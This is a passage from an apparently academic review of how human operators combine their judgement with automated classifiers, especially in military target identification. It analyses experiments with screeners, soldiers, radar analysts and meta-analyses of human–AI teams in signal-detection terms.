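Students and paid volunteers have little reason to master an aid that they will use for less than an hour, which is a fair objection to these experiments. A targeting operator has had training, uses the same system for months and knows that mistakes matter. The baggage and face experiments address the objection that the images were abstract, but not this one about the observers.

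*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compares certified airport screeners with novices. The screeners detected targets much better, with an average score of 2.31 against the novices' 1.32. The aid improved the novices' detection but had no measurable effect on the screeners'. The study shows that professionals who are skilled at the task are not necessarily skilled at using an aid, but it does not firmly establish that experts benefit less, because the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance.

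Experience doesn't always improve judgement, with or without an aid. Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, though individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. In another study they cite, recognition software offered eight possible matches for each photograph. Passport reviewers who used such software in their daily work made errors on more than half of the trials, as did students.

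Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied people with longer training, giving professional radiologists different combinations of AI predictions and contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so uniformly, and the radiologists did not realise all of the potential gains from combining the two. The dot experiments leave out this kind of contextual knowledge. A radiologist may know the patient's history, and a targeting operator may know that a convoy is due on a particular road. Such knowledge can make a person's contribution more valuable than their unaided performance on images alone would suggest.

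Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT's news office, describes an experiment on diagnosing skin diseases. Non-experts deferred to a language model's advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. This is an advantage where a wrong verdict can do serious harm, but to judge the clinicians against the benchmarks, we would also need to know how many of the model's correct verdicts they overruled.

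The objection weakens the numbers more than the general finding. There is little reason to expect a trained operator's d′ to fall exactly 1.00 below optimal weighting, or every operator to show the same shortfall. The evidence here also gives little support for assuming that training alone brings people close to the optimum. A developer who needs a figure for planning should measure the intended operators with the intended classifier, and could use probability matching and coin flip as rough predictions until then. Bartlett and McCarley recommend probability matching for this purpose, but the baggage results suggest that coin flip is the safer assumption for visual search.

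### When most objects are not targets

The proportion of targets also differs between the laboratory and the field, and this may matter as much as training. The face-matching experiments contained equal numbers of matches and mismatches, and Bartlett and McCarley calculated their optimum as though the two colours were equally common. In those conditions, a "yes" from a good aid is nearly always right, so people who move their criteria too little reject too many correct verdicts. In the running example, where one object in ten is a target, only half of the nominated objects are targets.

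The effect of an undersized criterion shift depends on where the operator starts. An operator who knows that targets are rare should use a strict criterion of about 1.31 before seeing the classifier's output, and should lower it to zero after a nomination. An operator who shifts only half that distance ends up at 0.65. In a system that shows only nominations, this operator confirms 52 targets and 6 non-targets, and misses many valid targets.

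An operator who trained on test images that were half targets may start from a neutral criterion. If that operator shifts the criterion by the same amount after a nomination, it will be −0.65, and the operator will confirm 84 targets and 38 non-targets. Both operators make 54 errors per 1,000 objects, compared with 46 for an operator with the best criterion. The second operator has the same sensitivity and shift as the first, but wrongly confirms six times as many non-targets because he or she learned the wrong base rate from the training images.

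## When the human–machine pair does worse than its better member

On average, participants in the dot, baggage and face-matching experiments would have scored better by copying a good aid. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how far an operator can misjudge an aid before the pair does worse than its better member. This margin depends on how evenly matched the operator and the aid are.

### Too little trust and too much

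In the running example, the operator's criterion should be 2.61 standard deviations lower after a nomination than after a pass-over. Meyer and Kuchar divide the operator's actual gap between the two criteria by this ideal gap. A ratio of 0 means that the operator ignores the classifier, a ratio of 1 means that the operator trusts it as much as its accuracy warrants, and a very large ratio means that the operator copies it.

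The next table applies their method to the running example's classifier, paired with three different operators. Half the objects are targets, and the operator sees every object. The figures are errors per 1,000 objects, and the classifier alone makes 100.

| Actual gap divided by ideal gap | Operator with d′ of 1.00 | Operator with d′ of 1.68 | Operator with d′ of 2.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (operator alone) | 309 | 200 | 100 |
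| 0.25 | 184 | 140 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 103 | 59 |
| 0.75 | 102 | 86 | 51 |
| 1 | 99 | 82 | 48 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 | 68 |
| Very large (copying) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each column starts at the operator's own level, improves until the ratio reaches 1, and then moves towards the classifier's level. An operator who gives the classifier a little weight changes only the decisions that were nearly even, and the classifier's verdict should decide those. Every change up to a ratio of 1 improves the expected result. Beyond 1, the operator starts giving up judgements based on evidence strong enough to outweigh the classifier's.

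If the classifier is the better member, too little trust in it can make the pair do worse than the classifier alone, while too much only wastes the operator's contribution. If the operator is the better member, the risk comes from too much trust. An operator with a d′ of 2.56 working with a classifier whose d′ is 1 would do worse than alone once the gap between the operator's two criteria exceeded roughly twice the ideal. All of this assumes that the midpoint between the criteria suits the base rate and the costs. If it does not, an operator with the right gap can still do worse than these figures.

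Meyer and Kuchar conclude that a pair beats both its members only within a small window of trust, and the table shows why unequal sensitivities narrow it. The evenly matched operator gains from any attention to the classifier, and still makes only 68 errors at twice the ideal gap. The operator with a d′ of 1.68 must reach about 53% of the ideal gap before the pair overtakes the classifier, and the operator with a d′ of 1 must reach about 82%. A weaker operator starts further below the classifier and can improve less on its performance.

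### How people treat good aids and useless ones

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured this gap directly. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors who had to decide whether a rectangle came from a group of long ones (defective) or short ones (intact). By changing how much the two groups overlapped, the researchers gave half the students a d′ of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student worked with a weak aid and with a strong one, whose sensitivities were also 1 and 2.3, for 100 trials each. These were the average results:

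| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Gap between criteria: ideal | Gap: actual | Team d′: ideal | Team d′: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The evenly matched pairs did better than either member alone, even though the students kept too small a gap between their two criteria. The weaker students, paired with the strong aid, scored below the aid's d′ of 2.3 and would have done better to follow the aid without looking at the rectangles. Under the contingent criterion model, their half-sized gap alone would have lowered the team's d′ to about 2.1, so it accounts for most of the loss.

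The last row needs a different explanation, because the stronger students kept the ideal gap with the weak aid and still had a sensitivity below 2.3, the value for someone who perceives the lengths perfectly. The students never worked unaided, so they may have seen the rectangles less exactly than the design assumed.

Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, found a similar divide in a task closer to targeting. Their 120 observers searched computer-generated outdoor scenes for people holding weapons, with or without boxes drawn by a neural network. Observers who found more targets than the network performed better than it did. Those who found fewer did not surpass it even with its help, although its boxes reduced false alarms in both groups. The researchers sorted observers by hit rate afterward. Hit rate partly reflects luck and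 a readiness to say yes, so the division between strong and weak observers is rough.

In most other experiments too, people give good aids too little weight. Meyer and Kuchar summarise Murrell's 1977 study, in which participants looked for a longer line among 16 lines in four groups, sometimes with a visual cue. Participants responded to the cue less than they should have, and it helped them only when it showed which group to look at. A yellow box on a targeting screen can help in the same way, because it shows the operator where to look.

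In two experiments reported in *Mental effort in binary categorization aided by binary cues* (Botzer, Meyer and Parmet, 2013), participants classified patterned items as intact or faulty. According to Meyer and Kuchar, the participants relied more on cues of higher validity, but adjusted clearly less than the model requires.

The evidence on useless aids is mixed. The ideal gap for a useless aid is zero, so any response to it increases errors. If the operator in the running example moved the criterion by 0.65 in whichever direction a random light indicated, errors would rise from 200 to 246 per 1,000 objects.

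Students in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, kept responding to an invalid warning throughout the experiment, even as their performance improved. They found it hardest to ignore when the display integrated it with the information they were judging. But in Maltz and Meyer (2001), *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task*, participants tended to ignore useless and nearly useless cues, and relied only on highly valid ones. Meyer and Kuchar's general conclusion that people put too much weight on invalid aids is therefore less secure than their conclusion about valid ones.

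The displays may explain the difference. Maltz and Meyer showed a coloured cue and then, separately and briefly, the number that participants had to judge. A box drawn around an object in the imagery is more like the integrated warnings that Meyer's students could not ignore. Maltz and Meyer also found that the mere presence of cues changed how willing people were to take risks. Such a change moves both criteria together, which a ratio of gaps does not capture.

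### Why people misjudge the weight

Psychologists call the habit of moving a criterion too little "sluggish beta". People also do it without an aid, so distrust of machines cannot be the whole explanation. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, replacing the weak aid with the strong one should have widened the weaker students' gap by 2.3 standard deviations, but it widened by only 0.8. The term "sluggish beta" describes this behaviour more than it explains it, and it leaves open why anyone would respond to a useless warning, which should not move the criterion at all. Both the small shift and the response to useless warnings would fit people who start by giving any aid a moderate weight and then adjust that weight only part of the way.

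Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people could be ignoring the strength rating beside an aid's verdict to save effort. Saving effort is a less convincing explanation for overruling a good aid, because copying the aid takes the least effort and would have scored better. If people relied on an aid mainly to save effort, they should also rely on it more when the task is harder. But when Botzer and colleagues reduced the contrast of some items to make them harder to judge, the strength of people's responses to the cues did not change. The researchers concluded that cues reduce effort without necessarily making people overdependent on them.

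Participants in *Effects of cues on target search behavior* (2015) said that highly valid cues reduced their effort, but those in *Effects of cues in a binary categorization task on dual-task performance* (2016), who inspected products while also doing a tracking task, said that cues did not. The later study concludes that automation may lighten the overall load without making people work less hard. An operator who has less searching to do might therefore spend the time on other duties rather than on examining the nominations more closely.

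Effort is a better explanation for too much trust. In a 1974 experiment by Ingleby, which Meyer and Kuchar also describe, people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. They generally gave the cue too little weight, but when the cue was highly valid, they seemed to listen less and follow it more, even though the sound was still the better source of information.

Overconfidence would have the same effect as a criterion that moves too little. People who overestimate their own sensitivity will think they need to adjust less for the aid. Douer and Meyer's weaker students fit this description. With the strong aid, they had 46% of the influence over the outcome, whereas an ideal user would have had 12%.

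But overconfidence alone does not easily explain how the students behaved with the two aids. The gap they kept with the strong aid would have been right for someone with a d′ of nearly 2, and the gap with the weak aid for someone with a d′ of about 1.3. The same students judged the same kind of rectangles with both aids, so a single inflated view of their own ability cannot explain both numbers. They must also have underrated the strong aid. If they knew their own sensitivity, they treated the strong aid, which was right 87% of the time, as though it were right about 73% of the time. These inferences come from group averages, and a direct test would ask people to estimate their own accuracy and the aid's.

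### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, on tasks from diagnosing disease to spotting fake hotel reviews. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

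On average, the human–machine combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). For decisions among fixed options, which include confirming a target, the average against the better member was g = −0.27. Neither explanations nor confidence ratings from the AI made a significant difference.

The human–AI combination beat both members when people were better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

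Meyer and Kuchar's analysis offers a simpler explanation. If everyone gives the AI some weight but too little, a person who is better than the AI still gains from it, because even too small a shift improves on working alone. A person who is worse than the AI also improves, but often not enough to match it. The difference between the pair's performance and that of its better member would therefore change sign in the same way even if both people were equally good at deciding when to trust the AI.

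In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. If this was a choice between two equally common classes and the errors were independent, perfect use of a yes-or-no aid would have raised accuracy to only about 84%. In some conditions, participants also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of image, so they may have known where to overrule it, or the two may have had trouble with different birds. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, below the AI's own 73%.

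The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one system, because results varied widely between experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because when the two members are nearly equal, choosing the better one after seeing the scores favours whichever scored higher by chance.

A more substantial criticism is that participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the same 74 studies. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback. The average g against the better member was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest, though neither was clearly different from zero. Feedback seemed to help most when the AI also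 explained its answers. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

The signal detection experiments give reason to doubt that feedback is enough. Douer and Meyer's students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they had 50 practice trials with each aid before the trials that counted. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also had practice and feedback. Both groups still underused good aids.

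Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The pairs' average g was 0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better member. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples themselves. The result suggests that newer AI has not removed the problem, but the analysis excludes simple classifiers, so the 2024 figures are still a closer match for a system that labels objects.

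### Three standards for success

Much of the disagreement about whether aided people perform well comes from judging them by three different standards. The next table gives each standard for the running example when half the objects are targets and the operator can see all of them.

| Standard | Errors per 1,000 objects | The decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the operator alone | Fewer than 200 | Whether to give the operator the classifier |
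| Better than the classifier alone | Fewer than 100 | Whether the operator's judgement makes the classifier's output more accurate |
| As good as the optimum | 82 with a yes-or-no aid, 63 with graded evidence | How much better training or design could make the pair |

The operator who moves the criteria half the optimal distance makes 103 errors, which meets the first standard but neither of the others. When the operator is the better member, the first standard is stricter than the second, which is why Vaccaro and colleagues compare each pair with whichever member scored higher.

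Researchers call it complementarity or synergy when a pair outperforms both of its members, and some object to treating this as the test of a good system. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that complementarity is unsuitable as the sole standard, partly because it ignores the size of the gain and the resources the interaction uses.

A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* pointed out that an early version of the 2024 meta-analysis compared average performance, which does not show whether human supervision prevents rare, serious errors. People supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear those errors. The published paper acknowledges that keeping people in such a process may be worthwhile if they reduce those errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

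This objection has merit in targeting. An operator who rejects a few extra launchers but also stops a strike on a school bus may be worth having despite lowering the average score. But the right response is to count serious errors separately or give them more weight, and then compare the pair with the classifier again, rather than assume that the operator catches them. Legal or ethical rules may require an operator whatever the comparison shows, in which case a commander can use it to see how much the requirement raises or lowers accuracy.

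### If the operator can only reject

If the classifier's threshold stays fixed, the pair in a confirm-or-reject system can do worse than the classifier alone only by missing more targets, because the operator can reject valid nominations but cannot add false ones. For example, if the classifier makes 90 valid and 90 false nominations, an operator who approves them all reproduces the classifier's result, and no operator can confirm more than 90 non-targets.

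In the running example, where one object in ten is a target, the neutral operator rejects 72 false nominations and 18 valid ones. These rejections make the pair worse than the classifier alone at its original threshold only if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm.

The pair does worse than a classifier set at the best threshold for the error weights when a miss is weighted more than about two and a half times as heavily as a false alarm. At four times, the weighted errors total 130 for the pair and about 116 for the classifier.

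A weak operator can make the pair perform worse than the classifier alone and still appear effective. Suppose that a neutral operator with a d′ of 1 reviews the same nominations. The pair confirms 62 targets and 28 non-targets, so the review removes more than two thirds of the false nominations. A classifier strict enough to pass only 28 non-targets would have found 76 targets. The review therefore loses 14 targets and prevents no more wrongful strikes than the stricter threshold would have.

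The maximum number of false confirmations also rises if designers loosen the classifier because they expect an operator to filter its output. At the loosest setting considered earlier, the classifier nominates 96 targets and 180 non-targets. An operator whose criterion has drifted one standard deviation towards agreement would confirm 93 of those targets and 101 of the non-targets. At its original threshold, the classifier alone would have passed 90 targets and 90 non-targets.

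## Experiments with soldiers and image analysts

Military researchers have tested aided observers on tasks much closer to targeting, such as shooting at pop-up figures with live ammunition and finding a missile launcher in radar images. Most of these experiments compare observers' performance with and without an aid. Readers usually have to work out from the published numbers whether the observer and aid together did better than the aid alone, and often a necessary number is missing. Several experiments used students or volunteers instead of soldiers or trained analysts.

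### Twelve soldiers with an aid on the rifle

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) had 12 US military police officers fire live rounds at targets that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each run included ten targets in a camouflage pattern that marked them as threats and five in the standard US Army pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. They shot without an identification aid, with a perfect aid, and with one described as 60% reliable.

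The aid imitated a system that sends a coded signal to a target and listens for a reply from a friendly soldier's transponder. The shooter pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend" or "unknown". Such a system labels a target "unknown" when it receives no reply, so it can't distinguish an enemy from a friendly soldier whose transponder is broken or missing.

"60% reliable" meant that the aid recognised three of the five friendly targets. It returned "unknown" for the other two and for all ten threats. If "unknown" counts as a nomination, the aid had a hit rate of 1.00 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, so it classified 13 of the 15 targets correctly. The soldiers knew before each run which version of the aid they had.

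With the darkest goggles and no aid, the soldiers shot an average of 3.4 of the five friendly targets per run. With the perfect aid, they shot none of the 180 friendly targets presented over 36 runs. They failed to engage about one threat in ten in every condition.

Kogler graphs the averages for the 60% aid. The exact counts can also be calculated from the sums of squares in his analysis of variance, because only one set of whole numbers fits both those sums and his stated results. The next table compares these counts with two simple strategies. A soldier who copied the aid would shoot at every "unknown". A soldier who followed the both-yes rule would shoot only when the aid indicated "unknown" and the soldier, judging as if unaided, also considered the target a threat.

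| Light through the goggles | Friendly targets shot without the aid | Shot with the 60% aid | Expected from copying the aid | Expected from the both-yes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (of 60 targets) | 20 | 9 | 24 | 8 |
| 10% (of 60) | 22 | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| 2% (of 60) | 41 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| All (of 180) | 83 | 38 | 72 | 33 |

Soldiers with the imperfect aid shot fewer friendly targets than the soldiers or the aid would have shot alone, whichever goggles the soldiers wore. Their results were close to the both-yes prediction. The simulator determined which friendly targets the aid misreported, so the aid's errors were conditionally independent of the soldiers' errors by design.

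When missed threats are counted too, the unaided soldiers made about 3.3 errors per run of 15 targets and the aided soldiers about 2.1. A soldier who copied the aid would make 2, all of them shots at friendly soldiers. The soldier and aid together did no better than the aid alone if the two kinds of error count equally, but they did better if shooting a friendly soldier is even slightly worse than missing a threat. The comparison also favors the aid, because a soldier who fired at every "unknown" would still run out of time on some threats.

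The soldiers probably succeeded where others failed because this aid made only one kind of mistake. A reply of "friend" was never wrong, so they could accept it without weighing it against what they saw, and judge the remaining targets by eye. A classifier that produces both misses and false alarms gives no answers that an operator can always safely accept.

In poor light, the soldiers seem to have treated the aid's answer "unknown" as almost uninformative. If they never fired after hearing "friend", then with the darkest goggles they shot 17 of the 24 friendly targets that the aid had failed to recognise, or 71%. Without any aid they had shot 68% of friendly targets. These counts give little support to Kogler's view that the friendly fire that remained in poor light came from misuse of the aid, with soldiers who could hardly see relying on it and shooting when it wrongly answered "unknown".

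An answer of "unknown" seems to have justified a larger change in the soldiers' criterion than they made. Two thirds of all targets were threats, but ten of the twelve that received "unknown" were, so the answer raised the odds of a threat from 2:1 to 5:1. With data from the three pairs of goggles pooled, the unaided soldiers had a d′ of about 1.4, and their best criterion would have been about 0.66 lower after "unknown" than without an aid. Their false-alarm rate on the "unknown" targets implies a shift of about 0.17, which is small enough to be chance. Kogler instructed the soldiers to shoot all threats on sight and to minimise friendly engagements, but did not specify how many missed threats equal one friendly casualty, so there is no single best result to compare theirs with. If both errors counted equally, the best result would be about 1.7 errors per run, but it would involve shooting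 more friendly targets than these soldiers did.

### How little twelve people can show

The aid reduced friendly fire by so much that twelve soldiers were enough to show the effect, but they were too few to show that a rare error does not happen. If soldiers with a perfect aid shot one friendly target in 100, there would still be about a 16% chance of seeing no such errors in 180 independent presentations. The actual presentations were not independent, since each soldier supplied 15 of them. None of the 12 soldiers fired on a friendly target with the perfect aid, but this result is compatible with as many as 22% of all soldiers doing so at some point in the same test.

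The same caution applies to Kogler's conclusion that the aid had no adverse effect on combat effectiveness. He found no significant change in missed threats, but given the variation between runs, the experiment could not have detected a change smaller than about 0.6 threats in ten. If the aid had raised the miss rate from 10% to 15%, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

The aid did not slow the soldiers' fire, even though checking a target with it took 1.9 seconds on average. They fired at threats after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without one. Kogler concludes that they made up the time by deciding faster. These soldiers had only one task, a simple switch to operate and a stationary target.

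### Telling people how often "unknown" means enemy

A soldier can adjust to an ambiguous answer only if they know how often it is wrong. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with a simulated combat identification aid, telling only some participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance on the aid by the change in response bias. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than those who were not. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then studied ways of displaying the aid's reliability together with its identification.

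People who have to infer an aid's reliability may rely on it too much. Kogler describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) in which college students looked for camouflaged soldiers in pictures of military terrain, with an aid that was 60%, 75% or 100% reliable. Overreliance was more common than underreliance, even with the 60% reliable aid, and the students were not especially sensitive to the aid's reliability. The dot experiments found disuse instead, but both results would be consistent with people giving every aid a similar, moderate weight.

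### Highlighting that favours one side

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people in an immersive virtual environment, by day and by night. A detection system highlighted some of the figures. It was more likely to highlight hostile figures in one condition and friendly figures in another, so a highlight gave some information about a figure's identity. In a third condition, it was equally likely to highlight either.

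Highlighting helped the soldiers find figures, especially at night. They also told friend from enemy better when a figure was highlighted. When deciding whether a highlighted figure was hostile, they shifted their criterion to match the system's bias, but not far enough. This "sluggish beta" has also been found in other aided tasks. Soldiers doing a military task made the same error, which weakens the argument that it occurs because student participants don't care about the result.

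The contingent criterion model can be used to estimate how large the shift should be. Suppose, using invented rates, that a system highlights 90% of hostile figures and 60% of friendly ones. A highlight then multiplies the odds that a figure is hostile by 1.5. A soldier as sensitive as the running example's operator, with a d′ of 1.68, should lower the criterion by only 0.24. The absence of a highlight is more informative, because the system fails to highlight 40% of friendly figures and 10% of hostile ones. It reduces the odds that a figure is hostile to a quarter of their previous value, so the soldier should raise the criterion by 0.83.

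A highlight meant only to direct attention can therefore be weak evidence that a figure is a target, while the absence of a highlight can be stronger evidence that it is not. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about a known bias. Comparing their soldiers with the system alone would require more than the reported directions of change. It would require the rate at which the system highlighted each kind of figure, and the soldiers' hit and false-alarm rates for highlighted and unhighlighted figures.

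### False cues in radar images

See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, used real radar images from a US Air Force flight test. Every image contained a Scud missile launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. The 12 participants were volunteers from an air base. None had operational experience with radar, but nine had taken part in earlier studies with similar images. They had to click on the launcher in each of 180 images, once with four cue boxes and once without any.

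The boxes came from a working detection algorithm, which marked the four regions with the strongest signal. In a third of the images, the boxes surrounded the launcher and the truck, in another third all three vehicles, and in the rest only trees and other background. Across the whole set, one box in six contained the launcher.

| | Launcher located | Time to locate it correctly | Confidence (1 to 6) |
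|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.1 |
| Boxes, all images | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.4 |
| Boxes on background only | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

On average, the boxes made people more confident but neither more accurate nor faster. When every box was wrong, participants located the launcher less often than without boxes and took longer. In the most cluttered terrain, a correct answer took 14.5 seconds with false boxes, compared with about 8.5 seconds without boxes.

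See and colleagues conclude that an unreliable aid can be worse than none. They may be right, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of the boxes. The 79% without boxes is an average over all 180 images, while the 71% comes from the 60 images in which the algorithm missed all three vehicles, and those images may also have been harder for people. Participants' unaided score on those 60 images would settle the question. It must exist in the data, since they saw the same images without boxes, but the report does not give it. The drop in sensitivity, from a d′ of 1.8 to 1.6, was also not statistically significant.

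The groups of images may have differed in difficulty. In open terrain, participants found the launcher in 100% of the images where every box was wrong, but in only 86% of those where all three vehicles had boxes. False boxes are very unlikely to have helped, so either the images with only false boxes were easy, or boxes on three similar vehicles led people to choose the wrong one.

With boxes on the launcher and truck, participants located the launcher in 80% of all images and 53% of those with the most cluttered terrain. With boxes on all three vehicles, they located it in 88% and 82%. The boxes were equally accurate for the launcher in both conditions, with one right and three wrong. The researchers think that people may trust an algorithm more if its mistakes fall on vehicles instead of trees. A simpler possibility is that the box on the third vehicle completed the pattern participants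 had been briefed to look for, three bright, closely spaced returns. A false nomination can thus help an operator if it falls on something that usually accompanies a target, and a false-alarm rate does not measure this benefit.

The aid never chose among its four boxes. Picking one at random would locate the launcher in 17% of the images, far below what people managed unaided. The algorithm computed a strength for each region, and the score for always choosing the strongest would be a fairer measure of the aid, but the report omits it. The report also gives no false-alarm rate, in the sense used for confirmations, for either people or the algorithm, because every image contained a launcher. Most images in the field contain none, and an operator who can always assume that a launcher is in view never has to reject a whole screen of nominations.

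A later unaided experiment did include images without a launcher. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998) showed ten operators 1,560 simulated radar images with up to four cargo trucks as possible decoys. Heavy background clutter reduced the operators' sensitivity, but the trucks affected neither their hits nor their false alarms, perhaps because the trucks looked too different from the launcher. Clutter also makes detection algorithms give false cues, so it is a plausible source of correlated errors, although neither study measured the correlation.

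### Earlier trials of cueing systems

See and colleagues (1997) also review tests of cueing from the 1980s and 1990s, nearly all of which found that people did better with an aid than without. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, operators working alone designated the correct radar target with a probability of 0.67. The probability was the same with an automatic screener that added three false cues to each image, but rose to 0.90 with one false cue and 0.93 with none. The review does not report how often the screener marked the real target. If it always did, operators who saw no false cues could have designated every target correctly by following the screener, and they missed 7 in 100 by not doing so.

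Two experiments by Entin and colleagues used a classifier like the one in the running example. Participants searched distorted scenes in which about half the objects were targets, and an aid marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the non-targets. Participants who copied the aid's marks would have misclassified 10% of objects with the better aid and 25% with the worse one. They detected targets more accurately with either aid than without one, and most accurately with the better aid. The review does not report participants' hit and false-alarm rates, so it does not show whether they were also more accurate than the aid alone. In the second experiment, participants took about 25% longer to decide with an aid than without one.

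Extra information from the aid did not always help. In the first of these experiments, one version of the aid listed the three known targets most similar to each marked object. This version gave the best aided performance when the aid was accurate and the worst when it was not. A long explanation may make a wrong nomination more convincing, though the review gives no data on why this happened.

Weisgerber and Savage (1990) tested aids that recommended one of seven ship classes and were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Every aid, even the 50% one, helped people identify more ships correctly. Random guessing among seven classes would be right only 14% of the time, so an aid that is right half the time is informative. In a choice between target and non-target, when both are equally common, an aid with 50% accuracy would be useless, so an accuracy figure from one kind of task cannot be applied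 to the other.

### False markings and missing ones

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, studied markings for a soldier's headset, but tested them on 83 students and 57 online workers, using still pictures on an ordinary screen. The participants clicked on every tank they could find in grassland scenes where icons marked some of the objects. The system's only errors were unmarked tanks for one group and marked houses for the other. Its reliability ranged from 25% to 100%, and each person also searched nine scenes without markings.

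Missing icons never made people perform worse than they did without the system. They searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. But even a fairly small share of false icons, which marked houses, led people to miss more tanks than they did with no icons, and this effect was largest for distant tanks. They also clicked on more things that were not tanks.

In the false-icon condition every tank carried an icon, so someone who clicked on every icon would have missed no tanks. The participants missed more tanks than the system did, and more than they missed without it. Their hits fell while their false alarms rose, so a misplaced criterion alone cannot explain the result. They had become less able to tell tanks from other things. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the false icons overwhelmed people, who then gave up searching properly. Consistent with this, people spent less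 time on a scene as the number of false icons grew.

This directly challenges the assumption that an operator's sensitivity stays the same whatever the classifier does. The classifier in the running example produces one false nomination for every valid one, and in the condition with 55% reliability, 16 of the 36 icons were false. If operators look less carefully at such a screen, the error rates predicted from the both-yes calculation and the optimal criterion will be too low.

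The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. As reliability fell in the false-icon group, marked houses replaced tanks, so at 25% reliability there were only nine tanks to find in nine scenes. The other group always had 36. Observers tend to become stricter when targets are rare, which may explain some of the extra misses. The researchers also recorded false alarms as the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank, which this report calls a false discovery rate. Computing d′ would require the share of non-tanks that people clicked on, and so a count of every building or other object they could have mistaken for a tank.

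Soldiers in combat would be more motivated than the online workers, who received three dollars. Monfort and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that soldiers often search for long periods with little contact, and that even highly motivated people cannot sustain attention indefinitely. They recommend limiting how far soldiers can lower a detector's threshold for marking things. A soldier may reasonably fear a missed enemy more than a false marking, but may end up missing more enemies by choosing a more lenient setting.

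### What soldiers and volunteers say about their aids

People with false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on a non-tank. The participants did not seem to notice, since both groups trusted their system about equally, and neither trusted it more than they trusted themselves. The radar volunteers reported more confidence when they had boxes, although the boxes had not improved their answers on average.

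Military evaluations commonly use such ratings because they are easy to collect. See and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Becker and colleagues in which observers judged the tactical value of 16 target-marking systems. Only the two systems with hit rates of at least 70% and no more than one false alarm per image scored above 50 out of 100. These judgements help predict whether crews will switch a system on, but they are not evidence that a crew using it will strike fewer wrong targets.

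Designers of newer systems still study trust as an outcome. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examines how the accuracy of recommendations affects fighter pilots' trust when they control collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside them. Showing whether the pilot's approval makes the recommendation safer would require hit and false-alarm rates for the pilot alone, the software alone and the two together, which a trust score cannot replace.

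## Combining the two judgements by formula, by graded alerts or by selecting cases

In most experiments, practice, feedback and small rewards did not bring people close to making the best use of a good aid. A designer can instead make the result depend less on how the operator weighs the classifier's output. The operator can judge each object without seeing the classifier's verdict, and a formula can then combine the two judgements. Alternatively, the classifier can report a level of confidence with its verdict, or it can decide the clear cases and leave only the doubtful ones to people.

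### A formula for two separate verdicts

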